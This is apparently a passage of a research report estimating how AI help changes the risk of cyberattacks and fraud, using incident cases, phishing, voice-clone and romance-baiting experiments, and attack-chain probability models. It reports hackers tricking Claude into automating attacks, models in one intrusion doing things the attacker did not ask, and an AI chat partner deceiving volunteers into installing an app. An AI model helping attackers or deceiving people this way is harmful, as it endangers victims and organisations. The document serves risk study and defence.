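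ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents. That is plausible and fits the Monterrey case, but the article summarises other press coverage, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the FBI.

The removal test can only be applied to a particular attack, and the FBI didn't provide one in December. It named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. If the FBI's description is right, removing AI would change nearly every digital link.

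The phases the FBI lists end with data theft. An attack on a company in an infrastructure sector can stay within its office network, so the notice isn't evidence that AI agents have disturbed any machinery, and it doesn't contradict what Dragos found in industrial systems. It does mean that more intruders, including unskilled ones, may now reach the boundary between IT and OT.

### AI and damage to equipment

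The case that comes closest to AI contributing to physical harm is a campaign in Poland on 29 December 2025. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident-response teams, covers several targets that the same attackers hit that day. At 30 or more wind and solar farms, they disabled the controllers that connect the sites to the grid operator. The farms kept generating power, but the operator could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely. At a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, security software blocked a program meant to destroy data.

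In August 2026 the team disclosed another attack, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The intruders caused a steam turbine and a water treatment system to shut down, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). Operators responded quickly, and customers didn't lose heating.

The sign of AI was found elsewhere, at a manufacturing company that the group attacked on the same day. The attackers ran a script there to destroy files, and CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written the part that overwrites them. That part seems to have been designed to save time, but it was significantly slower than overwriting each file completely. The group also had another file-destroying program, which it used at the energy sites. Without AI, it could have used that program instead, and what is known about the turbine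 and the controllers would be the same.

So AI and physical disruption occurred in the same campaign, but at different victims. None of the cases above combines AI-assisted deception, an insider, a device and damage to machinery. The KnowBe4 case had the first three, but the intruder was after company data and got none. Other cases may exist that nobody has published or recognised. Fast16 remained unidentified for about two decades, and a victim can discover sabotage without learning that AI was involved.

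### How anyone can tell what the AI did

News reports about these attacks have tended to overstate AI's role. TechTarget reported that the applicant at KnowBe4 had used deepfake technology to get the job, but the company's own account describes a real person in the interviews and one altered picture. The cryptocurrency thefts described by the FBI relied on genuine footage, but the full headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) also said that the hackers had used "Deepfake Video Calls". Statistics compiled from headlines would attribute the whole $400 million to AI.

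Victims often can't correct this, because they saw only a face on a screen or a well-written message. The FBI's annual report on internet crime recently included a section on AI for the first time. The section covered 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to HCC's *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*. These figures depend on what people reported, so they could be too high or too low, and there is no way to tell which from the total. Someone who fell for a stolen video may wrongly blame a deepfake, while someone who answered an AI-written email has no reason to mention AI.

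Grimes writes that the FBI told KnowBe4 it knew of many more cases of North Korean employees, but that most of the affected organisations didn't report them or cooperate. Within weeks of KnowBe4 publishing its story, more than a dozen companies contacted it to describe similar experiences, and many asked to stay anonymous.

Investigators learn the most when they recover the attacker's own files, as Gambit Security did in the Monterrey case. Those files showed what each model did, including things the attacker had not asked for. Without such files, investigators rely on indirect signs. CERT Polska suspected that a language model had written one part of the script because that part differed in style from the rest and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. The FBI looks for very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of passwords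 the intruder has only just found.

Both methods have limits. Ordinary automated software is also fast, and a careful attacker can slow an agent down or clean up its code. Neither method would detect AI used beforehand to study a target or write a CV. AI can also make the attacker harder to identify. CERT Polska couldn't identify the attacker from the file-destroying script because the code, which was probably written by AI, had no distinctive features.

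Investigators may also have commercial interests. KnowBe4 sells training against deception, and Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommended such monitoring after the Monterrey incident. These interests are a reason to check their conclusions, though Dragos played down the novelty of what it found.

AI companies can see an attacker's requests and the model's answers, which victims cannot. Several have published cases of misuse. FDD (2025), a think tank in Washington, lists Anthropic's disclosure that Chinese hackers had tricked Claude into helping to automate attacks on American companies, and similar warnings from OpenAI and Microsoft. But each company sees only the use of its own models. The Monterrey attacker divided the work between Claude and GPT, so neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's own records would have covered all of it. If an attacker runs an openly available model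 on a private computer, no AI company has a record. A company's records also don't show what people do without the model, such as whether a helper in Texas has plugged in a laptop.

Even with a perfect record of what the AI did, the removal test requires a comparable attack in which AI played no part. The remote-worker scheme can be compared with its own earlier operations, since it was running before generative AI was widely available. The cryptocurrency thefts also allow a comparison, because the same hackers stage the same kind of call with real footage and, more recently, with deepfakes. There is no comparable attack for Monterrey. The recovered files show in detail what Claude did for the attacker, but nobody knows what the attacker could have done alone.

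## How well does AI deceive people when that step is tested alone?

A real attack that used AI can seldom be compared with a similar one that didn't. Researchers can create that comparison by sending AI-written emails to some people and human-written emails to others, then counting how many in each group respond. Much of this research is on phishing, which uses messages to trick people into following a link, opening a file or giving up a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the message to the recipient.

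### Written messages

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent each of 101 volunteers one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random. The volunteers were recruited around university campuses and told to expect targeted marketing emails. The click rate was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI working alone, and 56% for emails by AI with some human help. The AI had first looked up each person online, and its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Studies from the year before had found that AI needed human help to do as well as experts.

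Each group had about 25 people, so one click changes the rate by four percentage points, and the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person, using details such as recent projects. The AI therefore had more information to work with but only matched the experts' click rate. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

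In a far larger trial, reported in August 2026 in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. For about half of the employees, a search for their email address could find public information online. AI tailored emails to most of these people, and a senior researcher wrote the emails to 100 of them. Everyone else got one of two generic emails.

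| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring by AI almost triples the click rate. However, most people who got generic emails had no public information online, and they may use email differently. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who did have public profiles, grouped by how much information about them was online. Among those who got the AI-written version, 5.6% to 7.6% clicked, depending on the group. Compared with these people, tailoring raised the click rate by only about half. Each of these groups had only about 100 people, so the smaller estimate is uncertain too.

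AI writing alone gave no visible advantage. The generic AI-written and human-written emails did about equally well, although they used different pretexts and the human-written one resembled earlier training exercises. Czybik and colleagues cite another university trial, with 9,129 recipients, in which AI-written emails also matched human-written ones.

AI made tailoring emails faster and cheaper. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email and got 24 clicks from nearly 12 hours of work. The AI took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents for each of its 330 clicks. The human expert would still have been the better choice for an attacker who needed one particular person to click, but the AI would have been better for an attacker who could use any of several thousand employees.

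Stronger models might close the gap with the expert. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, and an informal test with ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered all the click rates. It also let the emails bypass its spam filter, but that seems to have made little difference, because its filtering systems flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the researchers tested on them.

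More information about a target did not make the AI more convincing. People with the longest public profiles clicked on 6.3% of the tailored emails, about half the rate of everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that the models wrote vaguer emails when given long profiles. People with long profiles may also be more careful, since they clicked slightly less on generic emails too.

Click rates depend heavily on the recipients and the pretext, so only comparisons within a single trial can show what AI adds. The fall from 54% in the first experiment to 10% in the second therefore doesn't mean that AI got worse at phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists earlier field trials, including one from 2017 in which researchers sent eight versions of a fake email to 7,225 students. The average click rate was 13.3%, but one version reached 37.3%. Changing the pretext, without any generative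 AI, made as much difference as the whole effect that Czybik and colleagues attribute to tailoring.

### Cloned voices

A cloned voice has to sound both human and like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested both in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people.

In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they answered yes about 80% of the time. They seldom made the same mistake with two real people with similar voices, so they weren't simply answering yes every time. In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and knew that some were AI-made. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

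Accuracy at those rates would be little help to someone answering a phone. Suppose a help desk takes 1,000 calls, ten of them in cloned voices. Staff as accurate as these listeners would catch six of the ten but also suspect more than 320 genuine callers, so they would soon learn to ignore their suspicions.

The listeners had never met the speakers, and the clips lasted about five seconds on average. Longer clips made it easier to tell real voices from AI, so someone who talks at length with a supposed colleague might do better. But the researchers had told the second group to listen for AI, a warning that callers don't give.

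Other studies had similar results. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners judged recordings of scam calls and were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on misleading signs. Many took breathing and hesitation as proof of a human speaker, and some mistook real people for AI because they sounded monotonous. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners tended to label clones as human, although AI voices overall did not seem more human than real ones.

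Practice may not help much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a short course of training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech, but the listeners didn't get better at telling it apart from human speech.

### Faces and video

People do no better than chance at telling AI-made portrait photographs from real ones, according to earlier studies that Barrington and colleagues review. The results for video are mixed. In some studies, viewers did only slightly better than chance with videos of people talking, but in a large study of fabricated political speeches, they were right at least 80% of the time.

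Barrington and colleagues think the types of video explain much of the difference. Viewers know how a famous politician looks and speaks, but an employee may have seen the chief financial officer only a few times. The 80% figure is therefore probably too optimistic for a case like Arup's.

These studies also used recordings. On a live call, the target can ask an unexpected question, which makes deception harder. But the impostor can hurry the target, blame a poor connection or have apparent colleagues agree. The Arup employee saw several familiar faces and had a task to complete, and nobody had asked whether the video was real. A test in which viewers judge one clip after another can't measure how often deception would succeed in that situation.

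### Winning trust over a week

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend someone online over weeks or months and then steer them into a fake investment. They interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, many of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

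The researchers then tested whether AI could build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, not knowing that one was an AI. They reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

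A difference of six people is not much evidence, and the two requests differed. The AI recommended a productivity app, while the human partners recommended a puzzle game. The human partners had received six hours of training and were doing this as part of their ordinary work, so experienced criminals might have done better. The researchers also asked the volunteers to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many real targets ignore strangers.

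After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some volunteers had wondered at the time, and one had asked, but they had accepted the AI's excuses. Evidently, people who can recognise an AI when asked may not act on their doubts during a friendly conversation.

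A criminal group that used AI this way would replace the largest part of its workforce, but not necessarily the people who take the money. The experiment tested the AI on building trust and making one small request, but not on the theft.

### From a click to a harmful act

The two email trials counted a click as a success. In a real attack, someone who clicks may still close the page, refuse to enter a password or call the security team. Recipients of the emails in Ukraine in 2015 had to open a document and then switch on a feature before any malicious code could run. A click rate therefore tends to overestimate how often one message would give an attacker access.

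Other experiments measure belief. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found AI-tailored emails more realistic and less suspicious than samples of other phishing emails. That makes a click more likely, but someone can find an email plausible and delete it anyway. Likewise, a person who believes a cloned voice may lack the authority to do what the caller wants. Gressel and colleagues measured an action, but it carried little risk for the volunteer.

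Testing a single message can also underestimate AI's ability to deceive. The Arup employee suspected the first message, which would have counted as a failure in an experiment that tested only email, but the video call that followed succeeded. An attacker who can combine channels, or try again the next day, may succeed even if each message would fail alone.

The job of the person being deceived matters too. Students who have signed up for marketing emails have little reason to distrust one that suits their interests. A help-desk worker may have a rule to call people back on a number already on file before resetting a password, and if the worker follows it, even a perfect voice clone gains the attacker little. Without that rule, the worker might be easier to deceive than a student, because helping strangers who have lost their passwords is part of the job.

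That situation is hard to reproduce ethically. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), AI systems phoned participants who were playing a role and had been given made-up sensitive information. This protected the participants, but people have less reason to guard made-up information than their employer's passwords.

### Physical tasks

None of these experiments had an AI persuade or pay someone to do physical work, such as carrying a device into a building. The closest task was installing an app at a friend's suggestion, and the 46% could be too high or too low as an estimate for physical requests. People may refuse more often because plugging an unfamiliar device into an employer's computer risks dismissal and perhaps prosecution, but an attacker could also offer money or make the task look like a routine repair.

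Criminals already get people to do such work, as the North Korean laptop farms show. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes frauds in which couriers collect cash or gold from the victims. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 725 complaints of this kind, with losses of $312 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. The report doesn't attribute the recruitment of these couriers to AI. The cases show that physical helpers can be worth a lot to criminals, but not whether an AI could find and manage them as well as a person can.

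### Losses reported to the FBI

In the FBI's report, AI-related complaints account for about 2% of all complaints received in 2025 and about 4% of losses ($893 million of $20.9 billion). "AI-related" means only that the complaint contains a reference to AI. A complaint from someone who invested in a fake AI company could therefore count, even if the criminals wrote every message themselves.

This matters because investment scams account for $632 million of the total. The figures could instead be too low, because the FBI suggests that many victims of these scams don't realise how far AI was involved. Only one year of figures is available so far, so they show no trend.

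AI-related complaints involved average losses of about $40,000, nearly twice the figure for all complaints. This doesn't necessarily mean that AI makes fraud more profitable, because much of the difference comes from the large share of investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI. Among investment scams alone, the averages are closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,000 overall. Even that gap could exist because people who lose more money write more detailed complaints.

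The Arup fraud resembles what the FBI calls business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked accounts or impersonation to obtain payments from companies. In 2025 this crime cost $3 billion, but victims mentioned AI in only 135 of the 24,768 complaints, which involved losses of $30 million. Either most of these frauds still work without AI, or the companies didn't notice that AI was used. Victims also reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which criminals can clone a relative's voice to fake an emergency.

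Financial loss is a particularly poor measure of deception that gives an attacker access. The FBI recorded 691 AI-related employment complaints, with losses of almost $13 million, and describes applicants using false voices or possibly deepfakes in job interviews. It says losses are low because the applicants generally seem to want access to the company's network. Someone hired this way may have completed the hardest deception in a longer attack before the employer has lost any money.

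## How much does one stronger link change the whole attack?

An experiment on phishing or voice cloning measures how well AI performs one link in an attack. A made-up example is the easiest way to show how to calculate the effect on the whole attack.

Suppose an attack has four stages, A to D, and the attacker has to complete all of them. A succeeds in 10% of attempts. B succeeds in 20% of the attempts that get past A, C in 50% of those that get past B, and D in 30% of those that get past C. These figures, and those added to the example below, are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. They don't estimate the risk of any real attack.

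### Multiplying the stages

The attacker's chance of completing the attack is the product of the four chances: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.003, or three in 1,000. In symbols, with a vertical bar meaning "given success at":

P(whole attack) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

Every chance after the first is conditional, so it applies only to attempts that have reached that step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) each use this formula in a model of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

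If AI raises the chance of success at A from 0.1 to 0.4, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.012, four times as often as before. The increase would be fourfold however hard the other stages were, as long as their chances stayed the same. The absolute gain does depend on the other stages, and in this example it is 0.9 percentage points. If B, C and D each succeeded 90% of the time, the same improvement at A would raise the attacker's chance from about 7% to 29%, a gain of 22 points.

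There is also a ceiling. Even if A always worked, the whole attack would succeed only 3% of the time, because B, C and D together would still stop the other 97%. Each stage has its own ceiling:

| Stage | Chance now | Whole attack if this stage always worked | Largest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.03 | 10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.015 | 5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.006 | 2 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.01 | 3.3 |

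The stage with the lowest chance of success has the most room for improvement. An AI that helps only with stage C can at most double the attacker's successes.

The formula treats each stage as either a success or a failure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because an intruder may map only part of a network, and some steps help an attack without being essential to it.

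Some security specialists object to using probability because attackers act deliberately rather than at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the system's owner still doesn't know when or how the next attack will come, and probability describes that uncertainty. They concede that past statistics are almost useless for predicting one-off attacks by hostile governments. For such attacks, the formula is more useful for finding which stage matters most than for forecasting.

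### More attempts

AI may also let an attacker try more often. At 100 attempts a year, the attacker in the example can expect 0.3 successes a year before the improvement at A and 1.2 after it. If AI also raises the number of attempts to 300, the attacker can expect 3.6 successes, 12 times the original number, although A has improved only fourfold. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns of an increase of this kind, because most stages of a cyberattack used to need skilled people and AI could do their work.

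For a disaster that only has to happen once, the chance of at least one success in a year is a better measure. If the attempts are independent, that chance is 26% at first, 70% after the improvement at A and 97% with 300 attempts. The fourfold improvement at A makes a disaster that year 2.7 times as likely.

Someone still has to handle the extra cases at the later stages. Of 300 attempts, 24 would now get past both A and B. If C requires a specialist who can take on only ten targets a year, those ten would yield 1.5 successes on average (10 × 0.5 × 0.3) instead of 3.6. Making A perfect would send the specialist 60 targets a year, but the expected number of successes would stay at 1.5. It might rise a little if the specialist could tell which targets were easiest.

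Online bank fraud is a real example of such a limit. In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), Florêncio and Herley argued that criminals had stolen more American bank passwords than they could use. These banks had to refund customers for unauthorised transfers, and reversed the payments when they discovered the fraud. A thief therefore needed a "money mule", often an unwitting one, to receive the stolen money and send it on in a way the bank couldn't reverse. When the bank took back the original payment, the mule bore the loss.

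Florêncio and Herley concluded that a small fall in password theft would not reduce fraud, because mules would still be scarcer than passwords. By the same reasoning, an AI that stole more passwords would not have increased fraud. Their evidence was indirect. Stolen logins sold for about 5% of the account balance or less, which suggests that buyers had trouble getting the money out. But in an earlier study the same researchers had attributed the low prices to criminals cheating each other, so the prices alone don't prove that mules were scarce.

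An attacker with more footholds than time can also sell some of them. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2026) describes a criminal economy in which "access brokers" and ransomware gangs specialise in different parts of an attack. Where such a market exists, the limit at C depends on all the specialists who might buy access, so one gang's shortage is weak evidence about that limit. A similar market is harder to imagine for steps that depend on a particular place, such as an employee at one power station.

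### Other routes past the same stage

So far, the attacker has had only one way past A, the deceptive call. Suppose a second route, perhaps a bribe, works 30% of the time, and the attacker can try both. A is then an OR node, where the attacker fails only if both routes fail. If the routes are independent, the chance of getting past A is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 0.37 before AI improves the call and 1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.58 afterwards. The improved call therefore multiplies the attacker's overall chance of success by 1.57, compared with 4 when the call was the only route.

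The gain is smaller still if the attacker can try only one route, for example because a failed call would put the target on guard. Murray and colleagues use a separate rule, CHOICE, for such cases. Before the improvement, a sensible attacker would choose the bribe and succeed 30% of the time. Afterwards, the attacker would switch to the call and succeed 40% of the time, only a third more often. An observer who saw the attacker switch entirely from bribes to AI-made calls could easily overestimate how much AI had added.

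Real statistics can be misread in the same way. Coker (2026), in *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*, cites Microsoft data in which phishing rose from 7% to 23% of incidents as the way in, while social engineering, apparently counted separately, fell from 15% to 7%. Some attackers may have switched from one kind of deception to the other. The percentages can't show whether the total number of break-ins rose, because they measure only each route's share, and a larger share for one route means a smaller combined share for the rest.

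### Targets that are weak at every stage

Suppose two stages of an attack each succeed against 20% of targets. If the stages are independent, both succeed 4% of the time. Now suppose half of the targets are lax, and each stage works 40% of the time against them, while the other half are so secure that neither stage ever works. Each stage still succeeds 20% of the time on average. But if the stages are independent within the lax half, both succeed in 16% of attacks there, which is 8% of all attacks, twice as many as before.

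The product formula still gives the right answer here if the second probability is conditional on passing the first stage. An attacker who has passed the first stage must be facing a lax target, so the chance of passing the second is 40%, and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Testing each stage on a separate sample of organisations would give 20% both times, and multiplying those figures would give 0.04, which is too low.

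Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the size of this error. They were studying two defences that might both miss the same attack, but the mathematics is the same:

P(both fail) = Q₁ × Q₂ + covariance

Q₁ and Q₂ are each defence's average chance of failing, and the covariance measures how strongly the same attacks tend to defeat both. In the example, the product Q₁Q₂ and the covariance are both 0.04. Littlewood and Strigini consider claims of independence "rarely (if ever) correct", and in some experiments the covariance was far larger than the product. Those experiments tested different versions of a program for shared faults, so they don't show how large the covariance is for break-ins at companies.

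The covariance can also be negative. If every target were lax at one stage and completely secure at the other, no attack would get past both. Security designers try to approach this by choosing defences that catch what the others miss. Anterola and colleagues state that their model leaves out correlation between stages, which could make its results too low or too high.

Dependence between stages also means that a fourfold gain at one stage may not produce four times as many successful attacks. Suppose AI doubles the average chance of passing the first of the two stages, from 20% to 40%. If all the extra successes are against lax targets, the share of attacks that pass both stages doubles from 8% to 16%. If they are all against secure targets, the share stays at 8%, because the attacker always fails at the second stage against those targets. Counting clicks in a phishing trial won't distinguish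 these cases unless the trial also records how well each recipient's employer is defended.

### Time

Suppose an attack takes 40 days, ten of them for stage A. If AI makes A ten times faster, that stage takes one day and the attack takes 31. An attacker who runs one attack at a time could then fit almost 12 into a year instead of nine. Even if AI did A instantly, the attack would still take 30 days.

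Coker explains that Microsoft's claim that AI has cut work from "days to minutes" covers what happens after a break-in, when intruders look for passwords, move between machines and take data. For a thief who only wants the data, that may be most of the remaining work. But saving a few days in the office network would hardly have brought forward the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, because the attackers spent months learning the control systems.

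Speed can also make a stage more likely to succeed by leaving defenders less time to react. KnowBe4's security team cut off its fake employee's laptop about 25 minutes after the first alert. A team that fast would stop an intruder who needed a day for the next step, but might be too late for one who needed ten minutes. A faster stage then shortens the attack a little and also raises that stage's chance of success in the product formula, perhaps by a lot.

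### The O-ring model

Economists use similar arithmetic for production. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a model after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because these ones malfunctioned. In the model, making a product takes n tasks, and a worker's quality q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is:

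E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × n × B

B is the output per worker when everyone works perfectly. Apart from the scaling factor n × B, this is the formula for an attack with independent stages.

Kremer shows that a better worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are already good. Similarly, the improvement at A added 0.9 percentage points for the attacker in the example and 22 points for one who succeeded 90% of the time at every later stage. Better deception should therefore add the most successes for groups that are already good at the other stages, such as a state agency with its own test equipment. But such a group may also be good at deception already, in which case AI would help it less.

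Small improvements in skill at every stage can also greatly increase the chance of completing the attack. If an AI adviser raised the attacker's chance of success at each of the four stages by a fifth, the overall chance would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). An AI that helped only at stage A would have to double the chance there to have the same effect. An evaluator looking for one large improvement could miss this kind of help.

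Kremer finds that when tasks are done in sequence, the best workers should do the later ones, because a mistake there wastes all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, while Rembrandt painted the face and hands. The romance-baiting operations likewise left the last step, taking the money, to senior staff.

The comparison is weaker where an attacker can try again. Kremer assumes that a firm can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. But five independent attempts that each have a 10% chance of success give the attacker a 41% chance that at least one will work, about the same as a single attempt with a 40% chance. An attacker can therefore replace one persuasive email with several less persuasive ones, but can't do the same at a stage where one failure alerts the target.

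Attackers who hand one task to AI can use the time saved to do the others better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's model to a worker with a fixed amount of time, who can concentrate on the remaining tasks once a machine takes over one of them. Suppose AI writes the messages and the attacker spends the time saved studying the target's machinery, which raises the chance of success at D from 0.3 to 0.4. Together with the fourfold gain at A, this makes the whole attack 5.3 times as likely to succeed as it was at first. Someone who studied only the messages would attribute just the fourfold gain to AI.

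Gans and Goldfarb also find that automation can raise the value of the remaining human work. A criminal group with plenty of AI-written messages might therefore pay more for an employee who can open a door. The findings concern lawful work, however, and the time saved by automation would not help an attacker whose next step required an insider they didn't have.

AI may contribute more when it does several neighbouring steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a series of steps in which AI can carry out an unbroken run, and find that gradual improvements in AI can produce disproportionate gains in productivity. In an attack, one plausible reason is that an AI doing several steps in a row saves people from checking and passing on the results between them, which an AI doing only one step does not.

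### Attackers who used to stay away

The calculations so far have assumed an attacker who was already active, but others may have decided that the attack wasn't worth attempting. Suppose an attempt costs $5,000 and a success brings in $1 million. With a 0.3% chance of success, an attempt brings in $3,000 on average, so a criminal who is only after money wouldn't try it. If AI raises the chance to 1.2%, the average rises to $12,000 and the attack becomes profitable. AI could also make the attack profitable by cutting the cost of an attempt to $2,000, even if no stage became more likely to succeed.

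Such a criminal goes from making no attempts to making as many as time allows, so the change can't be expressed as a multiple. Murray and colleagues therefore treat the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker as separate factors. They also compare attacks on small and large targets to see whether AI lowers the barriers to entry.

Lowering the barrier at one stage of an attack doesn't lower it at the others. Microsoft's blog post *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (April 2026) says that the barrier to sophisticated attacks "has collapsed", so that a motivated individual can now do what once took a state or a well-organised gang. But suppose newcomers with AI do as well at stage A as the experienced attacker and have only half the chance at each later stage. They would complete 0.15% of their attacks and need 800 attempts a year to match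 the experienced attacker's 1.2 successes. They could plausibly make that many attempts by emailing thousands of companies, but not if someone had to enter a building each time.

### Is AI harmless if the other steps stay hard?

People sometimes dismiss an improvement in phishing because breaking into a power station takes much more than a good email. They are right if the attacker has no chance of succeeding at some later stage, if the later stages are already working at full capacity, or if the attacker had another route that worked just as well.

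Making one step easier still adds risk when the other steps are difficult but not impossible. In the example, B, C and D together stop 97% of the attempts that get past A, but AI still makes successful attacks four times as common. To decide whether that increase is serious, Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the average harm per success. With 100 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected harm rises from $3 million to $12 million a year. With one attempt a year and the same damage per success, it rises from $30,000 to $120,000.

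This calculation treats every failed attack as harmless, but some do harm. With 100 attempts a year, the improvement at A raises the number of targets where the attacker gets past B from two to eight. Most of these attacks would fail later, but the owners would still have to find the intruder and repair their systems. The Triton attackers never completed their attack on the Saudi refinery, but they shut it down by accident.

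The other steps may also become easier. If a later AI model raises B from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance of a successful attack rises to 2.4%, eight times the original figure. The improvement at A adds 0.9 percentage points when B is 0.2, but 1.8 when B is 0.4. A developer who dismissed the improvement at A would have to reassess it after each advance at B, C or D.

### Does a large gain at one step mean a large gain in harm?

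In the same post, Microsoft reports that 54% of recipients click when criminals use AI in phishing, compared with about 12% in more traditional campaigns, and concludes that this changes the risk for every organisation. Microsoft calls this a 450% increase, but 54 is 4.5 times 12, which is a 350% increase.

Completed attacks would also become 4.5 times as common only if the extra people who click were as useful to the attacker as the others, the later stages had spare capacity, and there were no good alternative to phishing. With the alternative route from the earlier example, which works 30% of the time, going from 12% to 54% would make the attacker only about 1.8 times as likely to get in.

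The right baseline also depends on the attacker. Microsoft's two figures match those for spam and AI in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, where human experts did as well as the AI. A criminal who used to send spam might gain a lot from AI. A group that already employed skilled writers would save on wages and could send more emails, but each email would work no better.

Harm can also grow by more than the gain at one step. In the volume example, a fourfold improvement produced 12 times as many successes, and newcomers would add to that. The damage per success may change too. Anterola and colleagues hold it fixed in their main calculations, while Murray and colleagues allow for "target uplift", where AI lets attackers go after larger, more valuable or better-defended victims. If AI led attackers to victims who lose twice as much, the harm would double even if every stage succeeded as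 often as before.

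## How can a threat model include people and places as well as software?

An analyst has to list the links in an attack, and the alternatives to each, before calculating how strengthening one link changes the attack. A threat model does this by describing who might attack an organisation, what they want and how they could get it. If it lists only software flaws and network connections, it leaves out the employee who takes a bribe and the contractor who still has a key, so nobody will ask whether AI has changed what either of them can do.

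### Physical access and insiders in ATT&CK

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers some physical steps. Its matrix for office systems includes Hardware Additions, in which an attacker physically brings a device into a network. This technique replaced an older entry, *Unauthorized user introduces compromise delivery mechanism*. Another entry, *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020), covers hardware altered before it reaches the victim. The industrial matrix has long included attacks over wireless links, such as the one at Maroochy, and attacks that arrive on portable equipment such as a maintenance laptop.

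These entries describe a physical step mainly by its effect on a computer. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect unauthorized or suspicious Hardware Additions (USB/Thunderbolt/Network)* (2025) advises defenders to look for a planted device by checking computer logs for new equipment and for programs that start soon after it appears. The logs may reveal the device, but not how the person carrying it got past reception. MITRE also recommends physical inspection to detect altered hardware.

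Insiders are even less visible. An employee who logs in on an attacker's behalf looks much like an outsider with a stolen password, and ATT&CK can class both as the use of a valid account. That category describes the login, but an analyst studying the bribe or threat behind it needs another kind of model.

ATT&CK relies on published reports of observed attacks, so it has little coverage of steps that are rarely reported. An earlier version of ATT&CK included a note that public reports of real attackers using the Hardware Additions technique were scarce, although many professional security testers used it, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1200 Hardware Additions Mappings*. The reports may be scarce because attackers seldom plant devices or because victims seldom find them.

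### People, rooms and data in one graph

TREsPASS, a European research project of the 2010s, tried to put everything an attacker might use on one map. The map is a graph, meaning a set of points joined by lines. CORDIS's *Keeping unwanted trespassers out of your information*, a summary from the EU's research information service, lists its components:

- actors, such as employees and attackers
- assets, which can be objects or data
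- locations, and the paths between them
- policies, which control who gets access to what
- processes, such as computer programs

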